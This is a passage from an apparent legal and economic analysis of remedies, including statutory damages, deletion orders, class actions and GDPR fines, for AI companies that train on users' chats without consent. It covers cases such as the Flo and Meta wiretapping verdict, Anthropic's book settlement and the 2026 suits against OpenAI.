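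This arrangement is a very odd remedy for loss of control, though, because someone who objects to a company having their face would receive money only if that company did well with it. The fixed sums gave the Illinois residents bargaining power, but Clearview had little to offer except a share of its future value. An AI start-up with few assets and a valuable model could end up making the same offer.

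### Flo Health and the wiretapping law

California passed its wiretapping law in 1967, when lawmakers were worried about hidden microphones and tapped telephones. It forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and victims can sue without proving actual loss.

Flo is an app that tracks periods and pregnancies. New users had to say in a survey whether they wanted to get pregnant and when their last period had started. Flo promised to keep such information confidential, but its developers had built in Meta software that sent some of it to Meta as named "events" in the app. The Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) recounts evidence that Meta used the data for advertising and for its machine-learning technology.

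Google and Flurry, an analytics company, settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. On 1 August 2025 the jury deliberated for about three hours and found that Meta had broken the wiretapping law. In September Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict or break up the class, because all the users had seen the same promises and used the same software. He had earlier held that losing control over access to private information was a concrete injury, even if Meta later made the data anonymous.

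The users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). For about 1.6 million users in California, that comes to $8 billion, which JD Journal (2025) gives as Meta's maximum exposure. The total could be several times higher if every survey answer counted as a separate violation. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported that at a hearing on 30 September, Donato signalled that he favoured the users' plan for remedies but did not rule on it.

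The other three companies settled for far less. *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by the users' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow, puts the companies' settlements at $59.5 million in total. In October 2026 the judge said he would approve the settlements, but he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

The jury in *Rodriguez v. Google* awarded about $4.34 per user, a month after the jury in the Flo case made Meta liable for a possible $5,000 per user. The amounts differ mainly because the Google jury found no breach of a statute with fixed sums, so it had to put a price on the loss. Reproductive health data is more sensitive than most app activity, but probably not enough to account for a thousandfold difference.

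### Three thousand dollars a book

Courts have much more experience with fixed sums in copyright, and a copyright case has produced the largest settlement so far with an AI company. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) noted in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that copyright suits against AI developers carried potential damages in the billions. A year later, a suit by three authors showed how damages could reach that size.

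A group of authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, so the company did not need permission for it. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and kept them, and he allowed the authors to go to trial over those copies.

Anthropic's potential damages depended on the number of works. American authors can claim statutory damages only if they registered their copyright in time. Applying that rule and removing duplicates reduced more than seven million pirated copies to about 482,000 works. Anthropic would have owed $362 million at the minimum of $750 per work and $72 billion at the maximum for willful copying.

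Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The deal did not include the models, so Anthropic kept them.

Anthropic's settlement was for pirating books. If it had bought a copy of each one, it would have paid perhaps $10 or $20 for most of them, and under Alsup's ruling it could then have trained on them. The fixed sum therefore gives developers a strong reason to get their copies lawfully, but no reason to ask authors whether they object to the training.

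The two million chatbot users couldn't use this route. They probably own the copyright in any original text they typed, but hardly anyone registers the copyright in their chatbot conversations.

### Claims that federal courts refuse to hear

The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court reads this as requiring a plaintiff to have a concrete injury. Congress can set a fixed sum for a violation, but a federal court can't award it to someone the violation didn't harm.

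In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website that compiles profiles of people because his profile wrongly described him as married, wealthy and highly educated. The Supreme Court said that a "bare" procedural violation, such as publishing a wrong postcode, isn't enough to sue over. It also said that intangible harms can be concrete, and sent the case back to the appeals court, which let him continue.

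*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) went further. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names matched names on a government list. Sergio Ramirez found out when a dealer refused to sell him a car. A jury awarded 8,185 people a total of more than $60 million, including $984.22 each in statutory damages.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could recover, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It had kept the misleading alerts about the other 6,332 in its own files, which the majority compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas noted that the ruling might send such cases to state courts.

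This is a serious obstacle for people whose data never leaves the company. The chatbot users can answer that the company didn't just store their chats but trained on them. They can also compare their loss to intrusion on private affairs, which the Supreme Court accepts as a concrete harm. Judge Donato made that comparison in the Flo case, as did the Ninth Circuit in *In re Facebook Internet Tracking*.

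The comparison works best for private conversations. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit threw out a wiretapping suit by a woman whose movements on a pet-supply website had been visible to Microsoft, because she had revealed nothing private. In federal court, each person needs a concrete injury to receive damages, so the user with the pancake recipe might get nothing.

State courts follow their own rules, and since *Rosenbach*, people in Illinois can recover without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. This has led to some strange arguments. After Clearview moved one suit to federal court, it had to argue that the plaintiffs had suffered a concrete injury, while the plaintiffs insisted that they were complaining only of "bare statutory violations". Biometric Update's *Clearview AI biometric data privacy suit sent back to state court* reports that the plaintiffs won and the case returned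 to state court. Many companies have therefore ended up facing fixed sums in the courts they were trying to avoid.

### Ruinous totals and how to limit them

Businesses mostly object to the size of the totals. Provance and Glickstein (2023), lawyers at Mayer Brown, write of "astronomical" damages in cases where nobody suffered an injury. Small firms that bought a fingerprint clock to record working hours face the same sums per person as Facebook. The law also keeps some products from people who might want them. Sony, for example, doesn't sell its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois.

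The Illinois Supreme Court answered in *Rosenbach* that a company can avoid this liability by giving people a form. That is a good answer for an employer that never tried to comply, but it is less persuasive for a company that asked for consent and worded the request wrongly, or whose privacy setting failed because of a bug.

A second complaint is that settlements have little to do with harm. Facebook paid $650 million for scanning faces in photos, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million. These differences reflect the size of each class, the strength of the evidence and what each company could afford. Facebook's settlement came to about $94 for each of the 6.9 million class members, less than a tenth of the $1,000 the statute sets for a negligent violation. Fewer than a quarter of the members filed claims, and those who did received a little under $400 each.

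But the critics have no accurate measure of harm to compare the settlements with. If people's control over their faces has no market price, $94 isn't obviously too much or too little. The complaint is stronger when the legal claim is weak, because a company with a one-in-twenty chance of owing $7 billion may reasonably pay $100 million to avoid that risk, even though it would probably win.

Legislatures can limit the totals directly. New York doesn't allow class actions for fixed sums unless the statute that sets the sum authorizes them, on the theory that a large sum per person is enough reason to sue alone. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that this rule doesn't bind federal courts. The federal Truth in Lending Act allows class actions but caps their statutory damages at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Under that cap, the chatbot company would owe each user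 at most 50 cents and would profit by at least $9 million from ignoring its users.

The Constitution also limits these sums, but the limit is high. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a penalty requiring a railway to pay $75 to each of two passengers it had overcharged by 66 cents, more than 100 times the loss. The Court said that a penalty violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense" and obviously unreasonable. An award of $1,000 to a chatbot user who would have wanted $15 is about 67 times the loss, so it would probably be constitutional.

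It is unclear how the test applies to a total award. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held in the ViSalus case that even if $500 a call is constitutional, $925 million might not be, and told the lower court to reconsider. That seems right in principle, but a company that wrongs two million people arguably shouldn't pay less per person than one that wrongs 20.

### Pricing the chatbot company's wrong

None of these laws clearly covers the chatbot example. The chats contain no fingerprints or faceprints, and a wiretapping claim would be difficult because users know that the company receives what they type. Suppose a legislature copies the Illinois sums into a law against training on people's chats without their consent.

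| Unit and sum | Total for two million users | Compared with the $10 million profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per person (negligent) | $2 billion | 200 times |
| $5,000 per person (reckless or intentional) | $10 billion | 1,000 times |
| $1,000 per chat, at 200 chats each | $400 billion | 40,000 times |
| Facebook's settlement rate of $94 per person | $188 million | About 19 times |

The company would owe $2 billion if the setting failed because of a bug it should have caught, and $10 billion if managers knew and went ahead. Taking fault into account is an advantage over European compensation, but it has no practical effect here, because the model earns $100 million over its lifetime. A company that can't pay $2 billion is no more deterred by $10 billion, and once it has caused enough violations to bankrupt it, further ones cost it nothing.

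The smaller sum could still affect how carefully the company checks its setting. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an undetected bug and, as before, a one-in-five chance that the company is held liable for it. The expected cost is $4 million, so a solvent company would spend up to that much on tests that removed the risk. Under the German guide figure, with one user in a hundred claiming, the expected cost of the same bug is $4,000.

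## Which payments would change a company's decision

A company that cares only about money will ignore its users' choice whenever doing so brings in more than it expects to pay. Call the gain $G$, the payment $A$, and the chance of having to make it $q$. The company has a reason to behave only if

$$qA > G \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad A > \frac{G}{q}$$

Training on the chats saves the chatbot company the $6 million that licensed data with the same effect would have cost. With a one-in-five chance of liability, the payment must exceed $6 million divided by 0.2, which is $30 million, or $15 per user, to outweigh that saving.

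This leaves out reputation and assumes that managers treat a one-in-five chance of losing $30 million the same as a certain loss of $6 million. A smaller payment would change the decisions of managers who dislike risk or expect customers to leave if the story comes out.

### The remedies side by side

| What the company pays or loses if held liable | Total | One-fifth of the total | More than the $6 million gain? |
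|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee with the surplus split evenly ($1.50 per user) | $3 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Licence fee at the going rate, or disgorgement ($3 per user) | $6 million | $1.2 million | No |
| The award per user in *Rodriguez v. Google* ($4.34) | $8.7 million | $1.7 million | No |
| German guide figure ($100), one user in a hundred claims | $2 million | $0.4 million | No |
| German guide figure, every user claims | $200 million | $40 million | Yes |
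| The average price users would have wanted ($15) | $30 million | $6 million | Equal |
| Early deletion order (retraining cost alone) | $40 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Deletion order after three years | $25 million | $5 million | No |
| Statutory damages of $1,000 per user | $2 billion | $400 million | Yes, 67 times over |

Neither the licence fee nor disgorgement would change the company's decision, because neither is larger than the company's gain and the company pays nothing four times out of five.

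A deletion order would change the company's decision by a narrow margin, and only if it comes early enough. If the model earns its money evenly over four years, the order must come within about two years and ten months. After that, the company loses less than $30 million by retiring the model.

### How the threshold moves

The required payment rises quickly as liability becomes less likely. It also rises if nobody sells data as good as the chats, because the company then gains the full $10 million:

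| Chance of liability | Payment needed if licensed data was available | Payment needed if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $12 million ($6 per user) | $20 million ($10 per user) |
| 1 in 5 | $30 million ($15) | $50 million ($25) |
| 1 in 20 | $120 million ($60) | $200 million ($100) |
| 1 in 100 | $600 million ($300) | $1 billion ($500) |

Without a substitute, even an early deletion order would only cancel out the company's gain. The company would lose $40 million on retraining and the $10 million the chats would have earned, and a fifth of that $50 million is $10 million, the same as its gain.

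If the company pays only the users who claim, each award has to be large enough to make up for those who don't. If all two million users claim, $15 each is enough. If one in 100 claims, each award has to exceed $1,500, the amount the Dresden court gave users of Meta's services. If one in 600 claims, each award has to exceed $9,000.

### Payments based on harm or on gain

Economists disagree with lawyers' intuition that taking away the profit is the natural way to stop a profitable wrong. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue for making wrongdoers pay for the harm instead. Their reasoning runs as follows:

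1. People know what they stand to gain, and go ahead if it exceeds what they expect to pay.
2. The acts worth preventing are those that harm others by more than they benefit the person responsible.
3. Courts make mistakes about both gain and harm, though these average out to zero.
4. A payment equal to the gain leaves no room for mistakes. If someone gains $1,000 and the court puts it at $950, the act is profitable, whether the harm was $2,000 or $200,000.
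5. A payment equal to the harm leaves a margin as wide as the difference between harm and gain.

In an example with a million imaginary people whose gains and harms range from $1 to $100, courts misjudge both by at most $1. Payments based on gain then lose 32% of the benefit that courts would achieve if they made no errors, while payments based on harm lose less than 1%. Even when courts misjudge harm by up to $25 and gain by only $1, payments based on gain lose 35% and payments based on harm lose 4%.

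A rough estimate of the loss can therefore deter better than a precise estimate of the profit. The chatbot users lost $30 million by their own valuation. If liability were certain, a court could underestimate that loss by almost 80% and still deter the company. But the chance of liability is only one in five, which leaves the court no room to underestimate.

Two of the premises are doubtful here. Courts' mistakes about loss of control probably don't average out to zero, since English data protection law may value that loss at nothing. The second premise depends on how harm is measured. If the court uses the $4 million that users would have paid to prevent the training, the harm is smaller than the company's gain, and on this theory nobody should stop the training.

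### Requiring consent or only payment

Whether anyone should stop it depends on what kind of right the users have. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying an amount the state sets. If the right is inalienable, the holder can't sell it.

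A setting that lets users refuse training on their data works like a property rule. If the company can ignore the setting and later pay a reasonable fee, users have only the protection of a liability rule, and they lack even that if the company will probably never have to pay.

Calabresi and Melamed think liability rules make sense when bargaining is too difficult. In their example, a town would pay up to $10 million for a park on land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000. The sale would benefit everyone, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, there will be no park. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land at a price set by the state. Accidents are similar, because drivers can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit.

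The chatbot company could leave out anyone who refused and train on the rest, so no user could hold up the project, and it had already built a way to ask users for permission. The case for a property rule is therefore strong for chats, but weaker for text from the public web, because developers often can't contact the writers.

A liability rule also underpays people who value something more than the market does. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a landowner with a sentimental attachment to land that neighbours would sell for less. The 200,000 chatbot users who would want $123 each are in the same position. Inalienability may suit cases like Anna and Ben's, in which one person's sale exposes another, because Calabresi and Melamed accept harm to outsiders as a reason to forbid some sales.

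### Multiplying the award

If a wrongdoer often escapes liability, a court can raise the payment in the cases it does hear. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that this is the proper use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If the chance of liability is one in five, total damages would be five times the harm.

A court could multiply either the harm or the gain. Five times the users' $30 million loss is $150 million, while five times the company's $6 million gain is $30 million. Multiplying the gain seems better where the law requires consent, because the aim is to make the company ask, and the court doesn't have to decide what control is worth. Polinsky and Shavell themselves suggested in 1993 that a payment of the gain plus an extra amount might work better than full payment for harm once legal costs are counted. They cited a study of non-car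 accident cases in which legal fees and other expenses came to nearly a dollar for every dollar of liability.

Nobody knows the right multiplier. It should be low for a wrong that anyone could have spotted and high for one that only a whistleblower could reveal, so a court would have to judge how well the company hid what it did.

The law also limits punitive damages. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, writes that the US Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence as a reason for them in favour of punishment, although states keep some freedom to pursue deterrence. The Court has said since 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which leaves room for a multiplier of five but not 50. The *Rodriguez* jury awarded no punitive damages, and awards under the GDPR can't include them.

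### Too much deterrence, or none

Statutory damages of $1,000 per user are far higher than needed to deter the company in the example, which matters if companies can't be sure they are complying. A developer that risks $2 billion over a mislabelled batch of chats might stop training on chats altogether, including those of people who were happy to help. Lower damages for honest mistakes would make this less likely. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that taking away gains regardless of fault discourages acts that do more good than harm.

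Courts' mistakes can also weaken deterrence. If a company that respects its users' choices still has a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit, behaving well lowers its risk only from 20% to 5%. The payment then has to exceed $6 million divided by 0.15, or $40 million, but a larger payment also raises the expected bill for an innocent company.

Raising an award beyond what a company can pay doesn't deter it any further. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) discusses this as the judgment-proof problem. A start-up with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million, so with the example's 20% chance of having to pay, its expected loss is at most $2 million. At those odds, any company in the example worth less than $30 million can profitably ignore its users. Clearview's victims ended up negotiating for shares in the company for much the same reason. Rules that apply before the harm, such as compulsory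 insurance or audits of training data, are a better response to such companies than larger awards.

### Who claims, and who pays the lawyers

Outsiders can rarely see what data a company trains on, so they usually find out through an employee, a leak or a regulator. After that, the chance of liability depends mostly on whether someone can bring a single case on behalf of everyone affected.

Opt-out class actions combine claims very effectively because hardly anyone leaves. Ballard Spahr (2019), a law firm that defends companies, calls the low rates of opting out and objecting good news for its clients. It cites an FTC staff study in which about three people in a million opted out of a settlement and one in 10,000 objected. At that rate, only about six of the two million chatbot users would opt out, and the company would face the claims of all the others.

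The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 class action settlements and found that fewer than 10% of the people notified filed a claim for payment. Carlton Fields' *Take Notice* reports a median claim rate of 9% and an average weighted by size of 4%. Notices sent by email, the obvious way to reach chatbot users, had the lowest claim rate. LexBlog reports a weighted average of 2% for email, compared with 10% for packets sent by post.

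Larger payments didn't raise the claim rate. In a related experiment, fewer than half of the participants who opened an email notice understood what it was. A court that wants more people to claim should therefore not expect a bigger award to achieve that. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class-action notices* stresses that people usually cash the cheques they receive, which is a reason to pay them without requiring a form. The chatbot company could do that easily, because it knows whose accounts had the setting switched off.

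Low claim rates weaken deterrence only if the company keeps the unclaimed money. Many American privacy settlements fix the total in advance, so each claimant gets more when fewer people claim. Oracle's $115 million fund paid $37.42 per valid claim (Open Class Actions, *Oracle Privacy Settlement Is Paying*, 2024). Apple's $95 million settlement over recordings by its Siri assistant paid 2.19 million claimants about $8 per device (Levine, *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement*, 2026).

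A company can pay a large sum without compensating anyone. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit approved a deal in which Google pays $62 million to lawyers and outside organisations over location tracking, and users get nothing (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*). The judges accepted that paying every class member was infeasible. The deal deters Google as much as paying the $62 million to users would.

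Lawyers' fees also reduce what users receive without reducing what the company pays. Law360 reported that the judge in *Rodriguez* called the $146.8 million fee, about a third of the verdict, "extraordinary" but justified. A third of the chatbot company's $6 million licence fee would be $2 million, which is unlikely to persuade a firm to fight a large company for six years, as the lawyers in *Rodriguez* have. With a small remedy, the company therefore pays little if it loses and is also less likely to be sued.

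American companies can lower the odds further with an arbitration clause, which commits customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. The US Supreme Court upheld such clauses in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which a couple had sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Few people would go to arbitration over $30, or over $15 for their chats.

Some lawyers use arbitration clauses against companies by filing thousands of claims together, since the company usually pays a fee for each. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate about 5,000 couriers' claims individually. If 10,000 chatbot users filed claims and each case cost the company $2,000 in fees, it would owe $20 million even if it won every case.

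### What regulators' fines add

A regulator can act without claimants, and in Europe its fines can reflect what the company gained and whether it acted deliberately. The GDPR caps them at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the example, a fine can exceed $30 million only if the company's turnover is above $750 million, so a smaller company with a one-in-five chance of being fined would still expect to profit.

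The chance of a fine may be much lower. The campaign group noyb calculates in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. Spain's authority issued 378 fines in 2022, while the country's police and traffic authorities issued 3.7 million speeding tickets.

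If the chatbot company had a 1.3% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $460 million to change its decision. But many complaints are trivial or unfounded, so the share of cases that end in a fine is weak evidence of the risk for a company that deliberately overrides two million people.

Companies can also delay payment. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, has imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2018 but collected only about €20 million, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?*. If the chatbot company appeals for five years and earns 8% a year on the money in the meantime, a fine has to be about $44 million to have the same effect as $30 million paid at once.

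American states can also collect large sums. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over location tracking and facial recognition, more than three times the *Rodriguez* verdict (Bloomberg Government, *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*, 2025).

### Whether fines and verdicts have changed anything

Most of the evidence concerns online trackers, which researchers can count by visiting a website. Lukic, Miller and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 websites for 32 months. The average number of trackers per site rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on sites subject to the GDPR and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others.

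If the first group had added as many trackers as the second, it would have reached 26.7 per site, so the researchers estimate that the GDPR prevented about four trackers per site, or 15%. But the second group started with far fewer trackers and may just have been catching up, in which case the estimate is too high.

In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) found a bigger difference between places. Popular websites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when visited from EU countries than from elsewhere. By then, EU authorities had fined companies 833 times, for a total of about €3 billion, for using data without a legal basis. But EU law also requires consent before tracking, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the consent requirement.

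France offers better evidence about enforcement. Its regulator, the CNIL, announced new cookie guidelines in October 2020, gave websites six months to adapt, and then began ordering them to comply. It fined eight companies a total of €421 million between 2020 and 2022. According to the CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), the share of the 1,000 most popular sites that placed more than six third-party cookies before the visitor made a choice fell from 24% to 12% between January 2021 and August 2022. Some international companies changed their practices across Europe.

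The regulator was assessing its own work and had no comparison group, but the timing is consistent with deterrence. That is somewhat at odds with noyb's figures, in which France fined companies in only 0.10% of cases. A few large, well-publicised fines and many formal orders may deter companies more than frequent small fines.

The effect of enforcement can wear off. HEC Paris reports that trackers declined after France fined Google €50 million in 2019, then rebounded. Condé Nast corrected its use of cookies after a formal order in 2021, but inspectors later found new breaches on *Vanity Fair*'s French site, and the regulator fined the publisher €750,000 (Digital Watch's *Vanity Fair publisher penalised for cookie breaches*).

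There is less reason to think that the *Rodriguez* verdict changed what Google collects, since the company responded by rewording its notice. The $425 million verdict should be compared with what Google gained from the disputed data, which the plaintiffs put at $2.36 billion. If they were anywhere near right, Google would have come out well ahead even if it had been certain from the start that it would lose. A lawyer at the digital rights group EFF told Bloomberg Government that it would take far more than $425 million to change a company of Google's size completely, but the gain from the data is a better comparison than the company's size.

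AI training is also harder to police than cookies. The French regulator could check a website from its own offices in minutes and return a month later to check for changes. The regulator would need the chatbot company's records to find out whether it had trained on chats whose users had refused.

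## Consent and the data used for training

Before training a model on chats, a developer decides whether to ask users for consent, what to do if they don't answer, and whether they can later withdraw consent. It also decides whether to buy text or copy it from the web. The remedies affect some of these decisions much more than others, because a court or regulator can make a developer pay for a loss of control only if it was unlawful.

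### What the main developers do with chats

Barrett found that most major chatbots were still trained on consumers' chats by default in September 2026. Policies differ between companies and change often. In 2025 the personal versions of ChatGPT had a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which was on by default. Google told users of its Gemini app that human reviewers read some chats, and that it kept those chats for up to three years even if users deleted their history. Anthropic had not trained on consumers' chats by default, but in August 2025 it asked users to choose whether to allow this, with the switch already set to yes. It said it would keep users' chats for five years instead of 30 days if they agreed.

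All three companies did the opposite for business customers, leaving their data out of training unless the customer agreed. A bank that buys a chatbot for its staff has lawyers to read the contract and can switch to another provider. Most consumers have neither advantage, so the business default is a fair guide to what people would ask for if they could bargain.

### Whether to ask

In the United States, a company that never asks users for consent and never promises them anything is hard to sue. Google lost Rodriguez v. Google because its privacy setting misled users. Illinois requires a written release, but only for biometric data. In the EU, a company needs a legal ground to train on personal data, so it can have to pay compensation and fines even if it promised users nothing.

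Even a company that does ask will sometimes be unsure whether a particular user agreed, for example because it has lost a record or worded the question badly. Suppose it is confident to degree $p$ that it has permission. Using the chats saves it $g$, the price of licensed data. If it had no permission, it faces a payment $A$ with probability $q$. It gains by using the chats when

$$g > (1-p)\,qA \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{g}{qA}$$

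In the chatbot example $g$ is $3 per user and $q$ is one in five:

| Payment per user who had not agreed | Expected payment | How sure the company must be before it trains |
|---|---|---|
| $3 licence fee | $0.60 | Not at all |
| $100 guide figure, if everyone claims | $20 | 85% |
| $1,000 fixed sum | $200 | 98.5% |

The licence fee would lead a company that cares only about money to train on every chat, including those it knows it has no permission to use. A careful company facing the fixed sum would ask for permission on a separate screen, store each answer with the chats, and treat a missing record as a refusal.

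### What silence means

Few users change a default, so the default matters more than the wording of the consent question. In the gift-card experiment, only about one in ten shoppers who started with a non-anonymous card switched to an anonymous one.

The CJEU held in 2019, in a case about the lottery website Planet49, that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A company that relies on consent in the EU must therefore leave training off by default. One that relies on legitimate interests can turn it on by default, if its reasons outweigh users' interests and it lets them object.

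In the example used to divide up the model's profit, chats from users who allowed training added $18 million. If most of those users had never opened the settings, a company that left training off by default would lose much of that sum. No American remedy described so far would clearly make a company pay for turning training on by default, as long as it was honest about it. A careful firm in the EU would either leave training off by default, or turn it on, record why it thinks its interests outweigh its users', and let users object with one click.

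### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Three proposed class actions filed in 2026 concern what OpenAI does with chats. In May, Amargo Couture, a San Diego resident, alleged that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) reports four counts, including violations of federal and California wiretapping laws. Under the federal law, a court can award $10,000 or more per person without proof of loss, which would come to at least $100 billion for a class of ten million. But that law generally lets one party to a conversation share it, while California's requires everyone's consent, so the California claim may be stronger.

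In September two ChatGPT users alleged that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Their claim avoids two weaknesses in the claim of the two million chatbot users. The chats allegedly reached other businesses, as the successful plaintiffs' reports had in *TransUnion*, and a stranger reading a chat is more like a journalist listening to a voicemail than a training program is.

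Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports on the October suit, which alleges that the company took "highly sensitive and valuable data" from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it. Federal law requires a parent's permission before a company collects data online from a child under 13, but only regulators can enforce it, so private plaintiffs need another legal basis. A regulator could ask for the models to be deleted, as the FTC did with Kurbo and Edmodo.

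No court has ruled on whether the allegations in these suits are true, and the plaintiffs still need a judge's permission to represent a class. Rodriguez waited five years for a verdict, and a deletion order that late would probably cost OpenAI little.

### Whether liability only produces clearer wording

After its defeat, Google rewrote its notice and kept collecting the disputed data. Critics can therefore argue that this kind of liability rewards better-written notices and gives users no more choice than before.

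It may even discourage companies from offering a choice. The chatbot company's switch stops it from using chats worth $10 million and exposes it to a lawsuit if the switch fails. A competitor that tells users it trains on all their chats avoids both the loss and the risk of that lawsuit.

Honest wording still helps, because people who know that a company trains on their chats can leave out the name of their illness or use another chatbot. The median American in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed only $11.40 to go without chatbots for a month, so many could leave if the terms bothered them. But most people don't read the terms, and a user can't move to a more private chatbot if all the good ones train by default.

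Rewording a notice also can't easily justify training on old chats. The FTC warned in 2024 that a company that quietly changes its terms to use data collected under an earlier promise may be acting unfairly or deceptively. Rewording does little to address the October suit, because a clearer explanation doesn't enable a child who can't validly consent to do so.

The critics are mostly right about adults in the United States. If a company lets people choose how their data is used, liability for deception makes that choice trustworthy. But it takes a rule such as Illinois's written release requirement or the GDPR's right to object to make a company offer the choice. California's privacy law lets people stop a company from selling their data, but generally not from using it.

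### When someone changes their mind

Withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make earlier training unlawful, and Anthropic leaves the data in models it has already trained. Compensation and licence fees therefore apply only if the company uses the chats again after the withdrawal. An early deletion order is a stronger threat, since the company must be able to show which models contain which chats.

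How soon a withdrawal of consent takes effect depends on how the company trains its models. If it uses chats in the main training of a new model once a year, someone who withdraws a month after a release will wait another 11 months for the model trained on their chats to be replaced. If it instead uses chats only in monthly fine-tuning, and starts each round from a saved copy of the model that was not trained on any chats, the wait is at most a month. A careful company would choose the second method where it works nearly as well, and keep a list of the chats used in each round. The saved copy would also make a deletion order much cheaper to obey.

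Companies can't always keep a promise to delete data. In 2025 a court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to retain consumers' chats indefinitely. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the obligation ended that September, though the newspaper still wanted a set of data from the preceding months. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes how OpenAI also fought a demand for 20 million conversations. Users whose chats a company keeps under a court order have lost control of them, but the company has done nothing unlawful, so there is nobody they can claim compensation from. The only protection is for the company to store less data.

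### If training without consent becomes lawful

The same gap would be much larger if a legislature permitted the training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR, which would recognise AI as a legitimate interest. EU governments opposed it the following April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Later drafts moved the idea into a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding in itself.

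On 21 October 2026 the governments reversed their position and agreed on an article, now called 88bis. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), it allows a company to rely on a legitimate interest, rather than consent, to process personal data for developing or operating an AI system or model. The company must still weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who keep their right to object.

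The law allows sensitive data, such as health information, in training data only if it is there incidentally. A company that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. In that second case, information about a person's illness would remain in the model, and the law would accept an output filter even though this kind of filter doesn't meet the strict definition of unlearning.

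Noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), it argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's rights, even for people who have never been customers and for chats written decades ago. It also points out that the right to object would apply whether or not the new article mentioned it. Other campaigners call the change a "blanket permission", as Stroebele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

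Supporters say the rule would mostly confirm what regulators already accept. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports their argument that without it, European companies and their investors carry a legal risk that foreign competitors don't face. In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), trade associations complained that a recital was too weak, because each country could interpret it differently and small firms would struggle most. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister whose government led the talks, as saying the whole package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

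The company must still weigh people's interests against its own, so Noyb overstates the change if it means that any AI training would automatically be lawful. According to a document from the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, Czechia supported the article but asked for wording to make clear that all the existing conditions apply. But an infringement becomes harder to prove once the law names AI as a legitimate interest.

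The effect would differ between users. The two million who refused could still say that the company ignored their objection. The company might answer that a switch in an app isn't a formal objection, which under the GDPR usually needs reasons based on the person's own situation. Users who never opened the settings would be in a much weaker position. If one of them would have wanted $15 to permit the training, their loss is the same before and after the law changes, but after the change they probably have no claim to compensation. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that the right to object isn't much help to them either once their chats are in a trained model.

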